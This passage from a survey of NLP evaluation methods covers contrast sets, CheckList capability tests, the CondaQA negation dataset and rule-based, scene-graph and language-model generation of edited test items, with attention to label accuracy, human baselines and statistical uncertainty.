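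*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that all-or-nothing scoring systematically underestimates models on tests such as Winoground. Each Winoground group has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Under the usual rule, a model must score each picture higher with its own caption than with the other caption, and each caption higher with its own picture than with the other picture. Zhu and colleagues require only that the correct matching have a higher total score than the wrong one. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 69.8% to 91.4%, above the estimated human score of 85.5%.

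Their rule is also easier to satisfy by luck, since random guessing passes one time in two instead of one in six. It also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one picture. The equivalent for film reviews would be to tell a model that exactly one of two versions is favourable and ask which. Wording that both versions share would then push both scores in the same direction, and its effect would largely cancel out, so a model that relied on it might still pass. The stricter rule therefore seems better for detecting shortcuts.

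### Whether the edited items are simply harder

A model might also do worse on edited items because they are harder than the originals or because more of their labels are wrong. If so, people should do worse on them too. Gardner and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using at least 100 original items from each and one edited version of every item. They answered the items themselves, but each person answered only items that someone else had written.

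| Dataset | People, original items | People, edited items | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

People's scores fell less than the model's in every case. But on Quoref, people lost almost half as much as the model, so some of its edited questions are probably harder or have doubtful labels.

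The samples are small. With 100 items and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of a score is 3 points, about as large as the difference between people and model on PERSPECTRUM. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual methods for calculating error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. The models' scores are also affected when a set has several edits of one pivot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that questions that come in groups are not independent, and that ignoring this can make a result look more certain than it is. The 339 BoolQ questions may carry little more information than 70 independent ones. Scores on sets of very similar items can also change from one training run to the next. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) recommends reporting several runs, but Gardner and colleagues give one figure per model.

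The subjects were researchers who knew what the datasets should test, so they were not typical readers. On the HANS test set, McCoy and colleagues found a 21-point gap between linguists and crowd workers. The control shows that careful experts can answer the edited items about as well as the originals, which rules out widespread labelling errors in these four datasets. It does not cover DROP, MC-TACO or parsing, where the models' scores fell most.

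For DROP, the scores by type of edit provide some indirect evidence. The model scored 67.5 F1 on questions with an added reasoning step and 47.3 F1 on those with reordered events, although adding a step is the more obvious way to make a question harder.

If the edited sentences were merely harder, the parser would have got fewer of them right, but its scores on the original and edited sentences would not explain why it got both right in so few pairs. Some labelling errors could produce this pattern. If an edit left the attachment unchanged but the editor recorded a change, a good parser would seem to get the original right and the edited version wrong. This may have happened in some cases, since only one person made and labelled the edits, but it would not explain the 43 pairs in which the parser got only the edited sentence right.

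Khashabi and colleagues ran a larger control in which crowd workers edited about 4,000 BoolQ questions into a collection of about 17,000. People scored 89.0% on the original questions and 89.4% on the new collection, while RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 68.7%. However, the design favoured people. The workers had to keep editing until RoBERTa had low confidence in the right answer, and the researchers removed questions on which annotators disagreed. The human score on the new questions is also a majority vote of five people. RoBERTa did slightly better (71.1%) on the smaller BoolQ set by Gardner's team, where no model guided the edits, but nobody had measured human performance on it.

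Gardner and colleagues did not report how consistent people were, but Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) did for a later dataset, *CONDAQA*. They asked crowd workers to edit Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. The workers paraphrased the negated statement, changed what it negated, or removed the negation, and other workers answered the same questions about each version. People had an accuracy of about 91% and a consistency of 81%, while the best model at the time had 73% and 42%. People's consistency was well below 100% even though the researchers had kept only questions on which annotators clearly agreed, apart from some with the answer "don't know" that they checked themselves. A model's consistency should be read with that in mind. Consistency is still used on this dataset, and *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) calls it "arguably more important" than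 accuracy.

### What a pass shows and what a failure shows

A model that gets a contrast set right may still fail on an edit that nobody wrote, so its success does not prove that it has the ability in question. Gardner and colleagues therefore write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power".

A model can also pass by using a different shortcut. As Elazar and colleagues point out, scoring whole groups does not help when every item in a group contains a cue to its own answer. For example, if a crowd worker changed 3 stars to 8 in a film review, a model that only looked for star ratings would get both versions right. Editors can check for some of these cues in advance. Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT to guess from a passage alone which kind of edit it had undergone, and it did little better than chance. But this result only rules out cues that BERT could find in the passage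 without the question. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a model that sees only part of each item may find no cue, even when the full items contain a trivial pattern that another model could exploit.

Failing is more informative, but it does not show why the model's decision boundary is wrong. The model may be using a shortcut, or it may lack knowledge that the edit made relevant. One of the parsing edits changed "I need to get a job at the earliest opportunity" to "I need to get a job at House of Pies". A parser that had never seen a name like this might get the sentence wrong without having any fixed preference.

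*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to narrow down the cause, which is to train the model a little more on a small number of the difficult items and test it again on both kinds of item:

- If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If it still fails on the difficult items, the weakness is probably in the model itself.
- If it gets worse on the original items, the two collections conflict in some way. For example, a cue that helps on one may mislead on the other.

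*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the third result for a RoBERTa model that judges statements about tables. Extra training on edited tables improved its score on other edited tables but lowered its score on the original test sets. The suggested explanation is that the model had relied on cues in the original data that did not work on the edited tables. This is plausible, but the experiment does not identify the cues.

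To identify a shortcut, researchers need to change a possible cue while keeping the right answer the same. A label-changing edit instead alters whatever determines the right answer and leaves possible cues in place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that look for the error in a record of another system's actions. It moves one cue and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. The parsing pairs suggest that the parser usually ignored the noun after the preposition, but they cannot show whether it relied on the verb, the preposition or the word order. Testing that would require changing each of these separately while keeping the correct attachment the same.

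### The risk of underclaiming

Results like those from 2020 are easy to overinterpret in another way. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), also first author on the SNLI paper, complains that researchers often describe language models as less capable than they are, partly in reaction to hype. He gives two reasons that matter here.

Research papers continue to discuss the failures of outdated models. A 2017 experiment showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage often caused models to answer a question wrongly. On one version of this test, the best model of 2017 scored 39 and a 2019 model scored 69, about halving the error, but researchers kept citing the original result as if it applied to current systems. Bowman also looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

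He also criticizes test sets made up of items that a particular model gets wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. That score doesn't measure how often the model fails on other items. Because people disagree about some labels, someone could even build such a test against a careful human annotator.

Bowman thinks that underclaiming does practical harm. A company that can see its system working will not listen to researchers who insist the system understands nothing, even when they are right that it causes harm. Researchers who underestimate present systems will also be poorly prepared for more powerful ones. He suggests that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

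The first complaint applies fully to the table of 2020 results, because those models are several generations old and their scores are not evidence about current ones. The complaint about adversarial tests mostly does not apply. Bowman himself cites the paper by Gardner and colleagues as an example of more careful evaluation, and their editors did not select edits by checking whether a model got them wrong. The crowd-edited BoolQ questions are an exception, because RoBERTa's confidence guided the editing. When a contrast set is built without a model, a low score does not result from how the edits were selected. A better parser could get all 150 pairs right, whereas the model targeted by a fully adversarial test scores zero however good it is.

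## Testing one linguistic capability at a time

A consistency score shows how often a model fails, but not what it fails at. One way to find out is to organise a test by capability, meaning the linguistic skills that a competent reader brings to a task, such as handling negation or following the order of events. (Despite the similar name, a "competency problem" is something else: an idealised task in which no single word predicts the label.)

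### CheckList

Software engineers often test a program by checking what it does with chosen inputs, without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language models. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns, and the tester fills in as many cells as make sense for the task. They suggest starting with ten capabilities:

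- vocabulary, including parts of speech
- taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories)
- robustness to typos and irrelevant changes
- named entities, such as people and places
- fairness
- time, including the order of events
- negation
- coreference (whom "she" or "the former" refers to)
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
- logic, such as symmetry and consistency between answers

There are three types of test, which Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate with sentiment classification.

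A *minimum functionality test* is a collection of simple items with known labels. One negation test used a template for sentences like "I didn't love the food", with one list of words for the negation, one for the approving verb and one for the thing. A program then produced every combination, so ten entries in each list would give 1,000 sentences, all negative. Google's commercial sentiment classifier got 76.4% of the sentences in this test wrong.

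An *invariance test* makes edits that should not change the correct label. For example, one test changed "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly there. The sentiment should stay the same, so the model fails if its predicted label changes and that label's probability moves by more than 0.1.

In a *directional expectation test*, the edit should move the prediction in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The program added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines. A model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

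The last two types work on unlabelled text because they only compare a model's predictions before and after an edit. This saves a lot of annotation, but a model that called every tweet negative would pass both of the tests just described, so these types are useful only alongside tests with known labels.

The next table gives the percentage of cases each model failed in some of the sentiment tests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the three commercial systems in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They had trained BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews.

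| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Changing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
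| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

These systems are long out of date, but the results show what an ordinary test set can miss. BERT scored 91.5% on the film reviews that contain a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the cases in the last row. A review can contain "not" without its label depending on it, so selecting reviews that contain a negation is not enough to test negation. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often customers would see an error, since nobody knows how common such sentences are in real use.

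Ribeiro and colleagues then checked whether the method helps other people. The team behind Microsoft's system, which already had its own negation tests, spent about five hours with CheckList. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they had not known about. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code.

A second study did have one. Eighteen people with some experience in the field had two hours to test a BERT model that predicts whether two questions have the same meaning. The table gives averages for groups of six. Participants rated the severity of the bugs themselves, and an outside rater gave nearly the same results.

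| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The templates multiplied the number of test cases, but the list of capabilities accounts for most of the extra bugs found. With so few people, the small difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

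### Labelling the edits in a contrast set

A contrast set can give a similar breakdown if its builders record which capability each edit tests. Gardner and colleagues did this for MATRES, a dataset about which of two events came first.

| Type of edit | Share of edits | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the text mentions the events | 49% | 66.5% |
| Verb tense | 31% | 61.8% |
| Conjunction, such as "once" or "before" | 24% | 60.0% |
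| Other | 10% | 61.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some edits changed several things at once. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model handles the order of mention better than conjunctions. But with 401 edits, the difference of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 6, so it may be due to chance. Also, in the published examples, changing the order of mention leaves the right answer the same, while changing the tense or the conjunction reverses it. A model that tends to give the same answer after an edit would therefore do better on order-of-mention edits, regardless of its ability to interpret conjunctions.

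The differences were larger on DROP, the dataset that requires counting and arithmetic. The model scored 67.5 F1 on edits that added reasoning steps, 53.2 on edits that inverted the meaning, and 47.3 on edits that reordered events. Only 25 of the 100 sampled edits reordered events, so the standard error of the 20-point gap between the highest and lowest scores could be as high as 13 points. The breakdown is a good guide to where to look next, but ranking the three weaknesses would take several times as many edits.

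Editors should label the type of each edit as they make it, because the type can be hard to recover later. The published DROP contrast set lacks these labels. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tried to recover them by hand. They could identify the added reasoning steps and the reordered passages, but could not reliably identify the edits that inverted the meaning.

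### CondaQA: a contrast set for negation

CondaQA, by Ravichander and colleagues, is the fullest example of a contrast set for a single capability. It has 14,182 questions about negation in Wikipedia passages and covers more than 200 expressions of negation, including "not", "in the absence of" and prefixes such as the one in "illegal". Thirty-six crowd workers wrote it over about seven months. Each worker edited a passage in three ways. A *paraphrase edit* might change "not homogeneous" to "heterogeneous". A *scope edit* changes what the negation applies to. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a musician's possessions "with the exception of" a guitar and a car, and after the edit only the car survives. An *affirmative edit* removes the negation.

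The worker also wrote questions about what the negated statement implies, and answered each one for all four versions of the passage. One question about the fire is whether the musician could use his guitar afterwards. The passage never states the answer directly, so a model cannot copy it. Scope edits changed the answer to 70.6% of the questions, and affirmative edits changed the answer to 77.7%.

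The table's first three columns of figures give the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly for both the original passage and one edited version. The last column gives the percentage it answered correctly for all four versions. Gill and colleagues tested the two 2025 entries on CondaQA's development set, and the other figures come from its test set.

| | Paraphrase | Scope | Affirmative | All four |
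|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| InstructGPT, without examples (2022) | 55.5 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 16.3 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA (2022) | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 69.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2025) | 76.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 | 48.5 |
| People | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 81.6 |

The columns differ in difficulty. A paraphrase doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 51.5% in the first column but only 8.7% in the third. A high paraphrase score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands negation.

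Comparing questions within one type of edit avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues took the questions that UnifiedQA had answered correctly for the original passage and checked its answers after the scope edit. It was right 91% of the time when the correct answer stayed the same and 63% when the correct answer changed. The model often kept its old answer when it should have changed it, much as the parser did with its prepositions.

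Without training on CondaQA, Llama-3.3-70B did better than UnifiedQA, but it got all four versions right for only about half of the questions. Both 2025 models are well behind the best current ones. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) covers only small models. Its best Llama model without extra training, which has 3 billion parameters, got all four versions right for 14.8% of the questions.

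### Who chooses the list

Testers tend to test the capabilities on the list they are given. In the CheckList user study, people without a list tested vocabulary, taxonomy, robustness and occasionally semantic roles, while the groups with the list together covered every capability on it. This supports giving testers a list, but it also means that a skill missing from the list may go untested.

The Microsoft team found some gaps in the list of capabilities, probably because they knew their product. They wanted to test whether their system handled whole paragraphs as well as single sentences, and whether it recognised complaints that depend on what people expect. For example, "There was no air conditioning" is a criticism only if the writer expected some. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and tell users to add capabilities specific to their task.

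Even a capability on the list is tested only in the ways somebody thought of. The commercial systems passed a simple fairness test by labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that passing does not show that the systems are fair, only that they are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

### Templates that sound unnatural

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of cases, but some are sentences nobody would say, which makes failures harder to interpret. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" and similar expressions into questions from six datasets, producing prompts such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer for 52% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form, and Claude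 Sonnet 5 did so for 40%.

These recent models have high failure rates, but a person asked this question might well assume the "not" was a typo and answer "Madrid". A model could do the same without overlooking the word. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but this does not rule out that explanation.

They offer a different explanation, based on the internal workings of several open models. In these models, the "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative such as "Paris", but sometimes not by enough to change the output. In line with this, the models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident of it. This is good evidence that the word has an effect inside the model, but it doesn't show how often the same models would mishandle a negation in ordinary prose. CondaQA's edited Wikipedia passages are a better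 test of that.

Logical templates can sound even stranger. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four rewrites of each. One of them is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" In the stacked-negation category, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 50% of the questions with reasoning mode off and 94% with it on. People might also need to stop and count the negations. Gu and Chen checked the wording themselves but did not study how natural it sounds to others, and they advise caution about claims of realism.

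### Whether a capability can be isolated

Reading even a short passage takes several skills at once. One CondaQA question asks whether the British politician Disraeli would have been flattered by a biography that explored his middle-class upbringing. To answer it, a model has to understand that his family was "of no great distinction" and that people who romanticise their origins dislike being reminded of them. A wrong answer could come from missing either point.

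Comparing versions of the same passage helps explain a model's errors, because the versions require mostly the same background knowledge. Gill and colleagues suggest that a model that fails on the negated passage but succeeds on the affirmative one probably cannot handle the negation. If it succeeds only on the negated passage, it may have used a shortcut.

However, this does not work if the edit changes more than its label suggests. Gill and colleagues asked researchers in the field to judge 31 of CondaQA's original edits of each type. The researchers accepted 90% of the affirmative edits, but only 65% of the paraphrases and 61% of the scope edits. They saw each edit next to a machine-written one that followed the definition more literally, which may have made them stricter. Gill and colleagues still consider the human edits valid, but think the crowd workers interpreted the definitions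 somewhat freely.

Simple templates do not guarantee that a test isolates one capability either. Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation with pairs of statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", and asked a BERT model who the doctor was. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time. Both arrangements have the same grammar, so most of what looks like a failure to handle negation is a stereotype about doctors. A tester who used only one arrangement would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

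A model's general habits can have a similar effect. Gu and Chen found that turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning mode reduced its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The model had become too cautious, at least by the standard of the gold labels. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, compared with 5 before, and every one of these answers counted as wrong. The drop could easily be mistaken for the loss of one logical skill. Some of the labels may also be debatable, since in modern logic "all A are B" does not imply "some A are B" unless at least one A exists.

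A single name on the list may also cover several skills. For the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote three tests about time, in which the right answer is always that the questions differ. The table gives failure rates.

| Pair of questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Is Jordan Perry an advisor? / Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor? | 61.8% | 96.8% |
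| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| A question about a woman's life before she became an agent / the same question about her life afterwards | 100.0% | 0.0% |

RoBERTa is much worse than BERT on the first test and perfect on the third, so it makes little sense to ask which model is better at "time". The problem is even clearer in the negation tests. RoBERTa always distinguished becoming "biased" from becoming "not biased", so that test alone would have given it a perfect score for negation. But it failed 88.6% of the time on pairs such as becoming "positive" and becoming "not negative", which count as the same question. A model would produce this pattern if it treated any two questions as different whenever only one of them contained "not".

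Tan and Blanco tried to improve models' handling of negation directly, by training them to predict from one Wikipedia sentence whether the next would contain a negation. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CondaQA from 54.1% to as much as 68.0%. Training only on words with negative prefixes or suffixes also helped with "not" and "no longer", but this may not reflect a shared skill, because RoBERTa also reached 63.9% after extra training on ordinary sentence pairs with no negation in the second sentence. About 70% of its improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with negation. However, the same control training lowered the scores of the other three models.

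## Generating contrast sets automatically

Editing by hand usually takes minutes per item, so researchers have tried to automate it. Gardner and colleagues expected programs to handle only the easier edits. Replacing words by rule, or translating a sentence into another language and back, can produce paraphrases that keep the label. To change the label on purpose, a program has to locate the true boundary between labels, and in most cases a program that can do this can already do the task. Gardner and colleagues advised people to spend their time on the label-changing edits and automate the rest.

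Programs can get around this difficulty in several ways. They can make only edits whose effect on the label follows from a rule, or work from a description of the item that already contains the answers. They can also write the edits and leave the labels to people. Since about 2023, large language models have been good enough at many tasks to write both the edits and the labels, though they make mistakes.

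### Rules over a grammar

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used the English Resource Grammar to edit NLI pairs such as "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice is playing piano", which has the gold label "contradiction". The grammar is a formal description of English that took more than twenty years to write. A program can use it to turn a sentence into a record of its meaning, or a record into sentences.

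1. The program parses both sentences. The first record contains a driving event, a driver called Alice, a car and the present tense.
2. A rule changes the tense in each record, to the future in the first and to the past in the second.
3. The program generates the sentences that the grammar allows for each new record. It never produces "Alice may will see Bob", because the grammar rules that out.
4. GPT-2, an early language model, scores the candidates. The program keeps the most probable ones, here "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano".
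5. Another rule supplies the label. If the edit has moved the two sentences to different times, entailment or contradiction becomes neutral.

The last step needs only the old label and the type of edit, so the program can label the new pair without any information about cars or pianos. Other edits to the same pair work the same way.

| Edit | First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
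| None | Alice is driving a car. | Alice is playing piano. | Contradiction |
| Different tenses | Alice will be driving a car. | Alice was playing piano. | Neutral |
| Adding "may" | Alice may be driving a car. | Alice is playing piano. | Neutral |
| Passive | A car is being driven by Alice. | Piano is being played by Alice. | Contradiction |

The rules have exceptions. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", although the tenses differ. Three experts labelled 100 randomly chosen pairs. Their labels matched the program's on 92% of the label-preserving edits but only 76% of the label-changing ones, which matter most, so about a quarter of those labels are doubtful.

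Even so, wrong labels cannot explain the results. On pairs with the first sentence in the future tense and the second in the past tense, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 93.2% on the original versions and 5.4% on the edited ones. A perfect model would have scored about 76% on the edited versions.

The method could transform both sentences in only about 20% of SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, and the grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences. A grammatical result can still be odd. For example, swapping subject and object produced "The mountain looks at the people".

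### Computing the answer from a scene graph

GQA is a collection of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in it, their attributes and how they relate to one another. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, used these graphs to work out the answers to edited questions.

One question is "Is there a fence near the puddle?", and the answer is yes. The program matches this to the pattern "Is there X near the Y?" and picks another object, such as a wall. If the graph contains no wall, the program generates the question "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and records the answer "no". It can also replace a relation, for example by changing "left" to "right" in a question about where the puddle is relative to the zebra. To keep the questions plausible, it favours replacements that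 often occur with the other object in other photographs. If it finds no suitable replacement, it skips the question.

Six patterns of this kind covered about 29,000 questions, or 22% of GQA's validation set. The program takes the relevant facts from the graph rather than the photograph, so its labels are only as accurate as the graph. If the photograph shows a wall that the graph omits, the computed "no" is wrong.

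To check the labels, Bitton and colleagues gave crowd workers the original and edited questions for 553 photographs. The workers' answers matched the recorded ones for 76.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the edits. Mismatches between photograph and graph accounted for most of the difference. The accuracy of the two models tested fell by much more, from 83.9% to 67.2% and from 64.9% to 51.5%. But the workers' low score on the originals suggests that many of the original questions were ambiguous.

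### Machine-written edits with human labels

Few datasets come with anything like a scene graph. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) let a language model propose edits to ordinary text and asked people to label them. The model was GPT-2, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can give it just a sentence, or add one of eight codes for the type of edit, such as "negation", "quantifier" or "delete". The user can also mark the words to replace. From "It is great for kids", the model might produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". A filter removes edits that GPT-2 rates as much less probable than the original.

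Crowd workers then saw each original with its label and labelled three edited versions, rejecting any that were not fluent. Because the generator did not aim for a particular label, 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, kept the original label, and Wu and colleagues dropped them from the contrast sets. In a separate check, crowd workers judged that a native speaker had probably written 76% to 86% of the edits.

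Labelling an edit took a median of 10 seconds, or about 36 seconds per usable NLI edit after quality control. The crowd workers hired by Kaushik and colleagues took about two minutes to write an edit, so Wu and colleagues put the time saved at around 70%. The saving is smaller for contrast sets if only label-changing edits count, because discarding the other 40% to 63% raises the labelling time to between 60 and 97 seconds per remaining edit.

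*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the user more control over what changes. Its generator works from semantic roles, such as who did something, to whom, where and when. To recreate one of the parsing edits, the program starts with "It has a diverse range of food at all prices and styles", in which the last phrase describes the food. It removes that phrase and prompts the generator for a new one that starts with "at" and describes where the "having" takes place. The generator writes "at every turn", which modifies the verb, so the new label follows from the prompt.

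Two of the researchers checked the generated edits for 100 original items from each of four tasks. They found a usable label-changing edit for 82% of the items from BoolQ, 81% from a question-answering task, 71% from MATRES and 65% from parsing. The standard was lenient, because a usable edit could still need minor fixes and, for parsing, only one of ten attempts had to be usable. In the parsing sentences, moving a phrase from the noun to the verb worked for 82%, and the reverse worked for 48%. These figures measure how often the generator produces an edit that a person can work with, not the accuracy of a finished test.

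### Editing by large language models

A large language model can follow written instructions, so researchers no longer have to train a generator or write a grammar. Labeling the new item is also easier for it than for a model given only that item, because it starts with the original label and only has to work out the effect of its own change. However, instructions written for people do not always make good prompts. When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions that CondaQA's crowd workers had received, they checked 16 of its scope edits (edits to what a negation applies to) and found none valid.

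They had more success after splitting the job into steps. The model first identified what the sentence negated and wrote a question with that as the answer. It then edited the sentence to change the answer and adjusted the rest of the passage to fit. Further calls to the model filtered out failed attempts. After ten rounds of changes to the prompts, 88.6% of the 114 scope edits in a final check were valid. The rates for other edits ranged from 98.2% for removing a negation to 65.0% for adding a reasoning step to a DROP question.

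One of the researchers made these judgements, and outside researchers were often stricter. In a smaller sample, that researcher accepted 87.1% of the generated scope edits, while the outsiders accepted 64.5%. Even by the outsiders' standard, GPT-4-Turbo did about as well as the crowd workers, whose scope edits passed 61% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may do better.

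Automatic generation is so fast that researchers may be tempted to check very little of the output. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite each of 1,500 SNLI hypotheses twice, once for each of the other two labels, which produced 3,000 items in 90 minutes. Lin reviewed 10% of them by hand and called the results consistently good, but gave no error rate. ELECTRA, a small model, scored 89.0% on the original test set and 83.2% on the edits. An error rate of only 6% or 7% in the new labels could explain the whole drop.

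### Checking labels with another model

Error rates of that size are realistic. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model approved edits meant to remove a suspected shortcut without changing the label. A human reviewer then checked 100 of the approved edits and found that the label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 NLI pairs. The errors were mostly subtle shifts from entailment or contradiction towards neutral.

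A stricter check removes more errors but also discards good items. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two language models judge 529 edits to restaurant reviews that people had already labelled. 89 of the edits had failed to change the intended label. Keeping only edits that passed both judges removed 84% of these failures and raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. But it also removed half of the good edits, some of them for poor fluency or other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover. If the judges tend to reject subtle edits, the remaining test will be easier.

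The judge and the editor may also make the same mistakes. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus corrects those that fail, and Sonnet judges the corrected versions. This will catch many errors, but a wrong label will pass if both models misinterpret a sentence in the same way. Checks by people or by a different family of models would reduce this risk.

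Human checks also have limits. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) made edits meant to damage the logic of scientific papers. Annotators accepted 88% of the changes to a paper's underlying reasoning, but they often disagreed about whether the resulting edits to the text affected its soundness. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because a change such as inserting "significant" can be read in more than one way.

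Some published success rates do not measure whether labels are correct. *iFlip* (2026) uses the "label flipping rate", a common measure of the share of edits that change a model's *predicted* label. This is suitable for explaining a model's decisions, but not for building a contrast set. It counts a harmless paraphrase as a success if the prediction changes, and it counts an edit that changes the correct answer as a failure if the prediction stays the same, even though a contrast set needs such edits.

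### Comparison with expert editing

The methods differ in where they get the new label and how much work they leave to people. The correctness figures are not directly comparable because each study used its own standard.

| Method | Source of the new label | Human work | Evidence on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert editing | The editor | 30 seconds to 15 minutes per edit | People scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower than on the originals |
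| Grammar rules | A rule for each type of edit | Writing the rules | Experts agreed with 76% of labels after label-changing edits |
| Scene graphs | Computed from the graph | Writing the patterns, once a graph exists | People scored 4.3 points lower than on the originals |
| Polyjuice | Crowd workers | About 36 seconds per NLI edit | Depends on the workers |
| Tailor | The requested change, checked by a person | Programming each type of edit, then checking | Usable edits for 65% to 82% of items |
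| GPT-4-Turbo | Human annotators | Designing prompts, then checking | 65% to 98% of edits valid, by type |

Generating an edit with a large language model costs far less than paying a crowd worker to write one, but checking the results can still be expensive. Gill and colleagues inspected 926 generated edits themselves and paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to the generated questions.

The scene-graph method makes the smallest edits, since it changes one object, attribute or relation and otherwise only fixes the grammar. The size of a language model's edits is less predictable. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. On one dataset, three models succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases, but their average edit distance ranged from 14 to 61 on a normalised scale. Large edits may remove the misleading words that a contrast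 set should keep.

Smaller edits can mean less variety. Wu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which could only replace individual words, stayed closer to the originals than Polyjuice but produced more repetitive edits. Experts can make any change they think of, but they also have habits. Ross and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of the new words in Tailor's parsing edits also appeared in the experts' edits of the same sentences. Combining the two would therefore give a wider range of edits than either alone. When moving a phrase to the verb, though, Tailor was more repetitive than the experts, with only 78% of its new words distinct, compared with 99% of theirs.

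### Patterns that the generator adds

An automatic method can create new shortcuts while exposing old ones. In the grammar-based sets, every pair with an added "may" is neutral, so a model could get all of these right by looking for that word. RoBERTa scored 99.1% on such pairs after extra training on them, and Li and colleagues concede that the model may simply have memorised this pattern. Wu and colleagues noticed that Polyjuice was slightly more likely to produce negative words than positive ones in some contexts.

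Prompts can have similar effects. When prompting a model to turn an entailment into a contradiction, Lin specified that the contradiction "must be obvious and leave no room for ambiguity". This instruction probably reduced labelling errors, but it also called for easy items. Gill and colleagues also suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the edits more valid but easier. Their generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for those written by people.

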